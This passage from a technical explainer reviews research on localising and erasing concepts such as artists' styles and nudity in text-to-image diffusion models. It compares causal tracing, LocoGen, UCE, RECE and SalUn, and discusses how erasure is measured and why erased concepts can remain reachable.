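Other tokens can carry the concept. AdaVD failed to erase Van Gogh from a prompt that also mentioned *The Starry Night*, probably because the words of the title are closely tied to his style. Doubling $s$ or erasing the title too fixed this. Zhou and colleagues set some tokens' attention values to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to see which tokens mattered. Zeroing the prompt's words removed Snoopy, but zeroing the end-of-text markers was more effective against nudity, which a prompt often implies without naming. Neither reliably removed the concept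 in FLUX, whose T5 text encoder attends in both directions and so spreads a concept over the whole prompt. UCE takes its memory key from the last token of a name, which suits a character like Snoopy better than nudity.

### Causal tracing in an image generator

The experiments on attention values show which signal makes the generator draw a concept, but not which weights store how the concept looks. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion to find those weights. They added noise to the word embeddings for the attribute of interest, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer matched the prompt. Then they restored the clean output of one layer at every denoising step and checked whether the picture matched the prompt again.

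The U-Net's 70 layers are cross-attention layers, self-attention layers, in which the parts of the image exchange information, and residual layers, which consist mainly of convolutions. Basu and colleagues traced objects, styles, colours and actions. They used 168 captions for objects and 560 each for styles and colours, and measured how well the pictures matched their captions with the CLIP score. To decide which scores counted as a recovery, they asked people to judge pictures from ten prompts for each attribute.

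Restoring any one of many layers brought the attribute back, and which layers worked depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. One cross-attention layer in the middle of the network mattered only for actions. The other cross-attention layers were mostly unimportant. Many of the important layers were self-attention and residual layers, especially in the second half of the U-Net. Basu and colleagues concluded that knowledge is distributed over the U-Net, unlike in language models.

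The conclusion from this experiment is less secure than the one from tracing GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues restored vectors at a single token, whereas Basu and colleagues restored a layer's output for the whole image at every denoising step. By the later steps, that output contains features of a half-finished picture that already shows the concept. Restoring it may therefore copy the picture into the corrupted run even if the layer's weights store no knowledge of the concept.

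They also found that restoring the outputs of certain layers gave nearly the original picture even with noise on the entire text embedding. The corrupted run could not have got the picture from the text, so it must have come from the restored features. The experiment therefore shows which layers' outputs are enough to determine the picture, but not where training stored it. It also shows that the U-Net can draw a concept without a usable text signal if its internal features are right.

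### One state in the text encoder

Tracing gave a much more localized result in CLIP's text encoder, which has 12 blocks. For all four attributes, the only state that restored the picture was the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the corresponding site was also at the subject's last token, but in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers.

Basu and colleagues used the finding to build an editor, Diff-QuickFix. It changes the output matrix of the first self-attention layer with the same penalised solve as TIME. The memory key is the input to that matrix at the subject's last token, and the memory value is the old output for a substitute such as "painting". An edit takes less than a second. In one test, they changed the model's president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The pictures' CLIP score fell from 0.28 to 0.23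 for the caption naming Trump and rose from 0.22 to 0.29 for the caption naming Biden.

They also applied the same edit to the self-attention layers of the other 11 blocks, and none of these edits worked. These failures seem to strongly support tracing, but ReFACT's edits to the encoder's feed-forward blocks worked about equally well in every block, even though tracing found no important state there. One likely reason for the difference is that ReFACT searches for a memory value that gives the right final output, whereas Diff-QuickFix copies the value that the substitute has at that layer. A copied value in a late layer may do little, because earlier layers have already passed information about the name along. As in Hase and colleagues' experiments with language models, the success of an edit depends on more than where tracing places the knowledge.

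Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found the single state in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 but not in Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. Knowledge again appeared to be distributed across the U-Net in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but only about 5% of U-Net layers had an effect in Stable Diffusion XL, and none had a strong effect in DeepFloyd.

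### A few layers control the style

Because tracing gave such different results, the 2024 study used another method, LocoGen. It changes the prompt for a few adjacent cross-attention layers and leaves it the same for the rest of the U-Net. For example, most layers receive the text embeddings of "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while two receive those of "a house in the style of a painting". If the house loses Van Gogh's style, those two layers control that style. LocoGen tries every group of adjacent layers, starting with small groups, and selects the group that changes the CLIP score most.

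In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two of the 16 cross-attention layers were enough to control an attribute. The pair starting at layer 8 controlled style, and the pair starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts, such as who the British monarch is. In Stable Diffusion XL, three to five of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough. In DeepFloyd, the layers varied even within one kind of attribute. Layers from 6 onwards controlled the picture of the British monarch, and layers from 12 onwards controlled that of the US president. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from these models and confirmed in 92.6% of cases that the switch had changed the attribute.

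Cross-attention layers were mostly unimportant in the 2023 study and decisive in the 2024 study, but the two experiments tested different things. The tracing experiment corrupted the name everywhere and restored one layer, which tests whether a clean signal in that layer is sufficient to bring the concept back. LocoGen changed the name in only a few layers, which tests whether the signal there is necessary. A cross-attention layer can be necessary for a style without being sufficient on its own.

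LocoGen's result also explains why a small edit can work. LocoEdit, the editing method from the same 2024 study, applies TIME's formula to $W_K$ and $W_V$ only in the controlling layers, with the subject's last token as the memory key. This makes the effect of LocoGen's prompt switch permanent. Basu and colleagues report that LocoEdit worked better than editing every cross-attention layer, and that it removed styles and objects and updated facts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL. For erased styles, the CLIP score fell less in 2.1 and XL than in 1.5. The edits largely failed in DeepFloyd, which they attribute to its T5 encoder spreading the concept beyond the subject's last token.

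They also tested individual numbers in the attention keys and values. They picked the 50 or 100 of 1,280 numbers that differed most between prompts with and without a style, and set them to zero during generation. This weakened the style, more so with 100 numbers than with 50, but also lowered picture quality.

LocoGen localises control, although Basu and colleagues describe this as localising knowledge. As with UCE, changing what these layers pass on doesn't show that they hold any information about Van Gogh's brushwork. The evidence is stronger for language models because their feed-forward blocks receive no new information from outside. When the blocks' outputs at "Space Needle" help the model produce "Seattle", the blocks must either have recalled the link from their weights or processed something that earlier layers had recalled.

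### Redirection and deletion

Factual editing and concept erasure also have different purposes. An edit to the Space Needle's location should change only its link to Seattle and preserve the model's other information about both, so redirecting the lookup is the whole task. Erasing nudity or a living artist's style is meant to remove the generator's ability to draw it, and changing the link between the name and the picture is only part of that.

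UCE changes the link. The layers that turn features into brushstrokes or skin keep their old weights, and the edited matrices can still return the old output for some other input. The toy memory from the earlier sections illustrates this. ROME's edit makes the memory key $(1,1)$ return $(3,1)$ instead of $(1,1)$, and the edited matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The input $(-0.43, 1)$ now returns $(1,1)$, so a different input produces the old output. The same holds for UCE, because it effectively multiplies the text embeddings by a matrix $M$ that generally has an inverse. For every output that the old $W_K$ and $W_V$ could produce, some embedding still produces it, in all 16 layers at once. Researchers have repeatedly brought erased concepts back by giving edited models other inputs.

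A projection such as CASE's comes closer to deletion. If it removes a direction from the output of $W_V$, no text embedding can produce that direction. But it too leaves the rest of the U-Net unchanged, and a concept may not be confined to the directions that the projection removes.

RECE, which Gong and colleagues published in 2024, repeats UCE's closed-form edit. After each solve, it finds text embeddings that still produce the erased concept in the edited model, adds them to the list of concepts to erase, and solves again. Kim and Qi say it combines closed-form editing with adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model to withstand inputs designed to defeat it.

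Zhou and colleagues compared RECE with UCE while testing their own extension of AdaVD. They erased nudity from three generators and used NudeNet to count what remained in images generated from the I2P prompts. They computed FID on COCO captions, apparently using the unedited model's images as the reference.

| Model | Nudity detections: unedited | UCE | RECE | FID: UCE | FID: RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
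| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 406 | 56 | 39 | 17.6 | 21.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 351 | 131 | 109 | 43.6 | 44.2 |
| FLUX | 460 | 162 | 154 | 27.0 | 28.3 |

RECE left less nudity than UCE on all three models, 30% less on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 5% less on FLUX. Its FID was somewhat worse on all three, but its LPIPS on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was better (37.5 against 46.8 for UCE), so RECE did not simply damage the model more. The table probably understates RECE's advantage, because the prompts are ordinary benchmark prompts and RECE was designed mainly for inputs that UCE misses.

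The solve can be repeated only so many times, because each round maps one more embedding to the same harmless output. This is probably what damaged UCE's model after several hundred artists were erased. Enough rounds could make the old output unreachable, but by then many other concepts would also have lost part of their input.

Methods that change more of the network can remove more. SalUn, which fine-tunes the weights it identifies as most important for the concept, left only five detections on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the same comparison. Its FID was 48.0, nearly three times UCE's, which suggests that larger changes considerably reduce general image quality. The low count doesn't prove that SalUn deleted the concept, since fine-tuning can also redirect a lookup.

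Redirection may still be enough in practice. If a company runs the generator on its own servers and accepts only typed prompts, $W_K$ and $W_V$ receive only embeddings that the text encoder produces from real text. Many of the embeddings that would return the old output may not correspond to any prompt. Whether the U-Net could still draw the concept then matters little, just as it matters little that a language model still contains information about Seattle.

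The argument depends on how well the edit covers the prompts people can type. UCE often failed on synonyms and almost always on deliberate attacks, so redirecting one name isn't enough even for a text-only service. A broader edit, or one that acts on the attention outputs, might be enough. The argument is much weaker for a model with public weights, because users can bypass the text encoder.

### Judging whether an edit worked

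Success is easier to measure in research on facts. After the edit, a prompt about the Space Needle's location has one right answer, and the researcher can read the model's probability for it directly. Side effects are harder to measure, especially in long generated text.

No such answer exists for a picture in Van Gogh's style. Researchers have to decide how much of the style is too much, and most use the CLIP score for this without an agreed threshold. AdaVD lowered the score by about eight points for Snoopy but only about two for Picasso, from 29.1 to 27.0, and Wang and colleagues count both as erased. Concept Ablation, one of their baselines, raised the score for Bruce Lee from 30.8 to 31.4 when it was used to erase him.

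Wang and colleagues warn that two common uses of these scores are misleading. FID for the erased concept can change a lot while the concept is still in the pictures. The CLIP score for another concept can stay the same even though the pictures have changed, as long as they still match their prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore use the CLIP score for the erased concept and FID for the others.

Wang and colleagues found that the nudity detector NudeNet could mistake a circle with a dot in it for a breast and an open mouth for male genitals. They raised its confidence threshold to 0.3 and still saw errors. Zhou and colleagues used 0.6. AdaVD removed about 85% of the nude items that NudeNet detected in Wang's paper and 77% in Zhou's, where 95 of 406 detections remained. The different thresholds make these figures hard to compare. The totals in Zhou's paper are also smaller than the sums of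 their body-part counts, so they probably count images instead of items, which would make the comparison even harder.

The choice of detector can also change which method looks better. Zhou and colleagues tested UCE and SAFREE, a method that adjusts the text embeddings during generation, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. NudeNet made 56 detections after UCE and 58 after SAFREE. They also used another classifier, Q16, on the I2P category of sexual content, and it flagged 24.7% of pictures after UCE and 1.9% after SAFREE. The two tests may not have erased exactly the same concept, but that alone would be unlikely to explain such a large gap.

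The localisation studies have the same weakness, because they also used the CLIP score to decide which layers mattered. The 2023 study set its threshold from people's judgements of a few pictures, and the 2024 study checked its results with human evaluators, so both are more trustworthy than the score alone. But a layer that changed a style only partly could fall on either side of the threshold. Meng and colleagues did not need a threshold when they traced a fact, because they could report how much probability each restored vector recovered.
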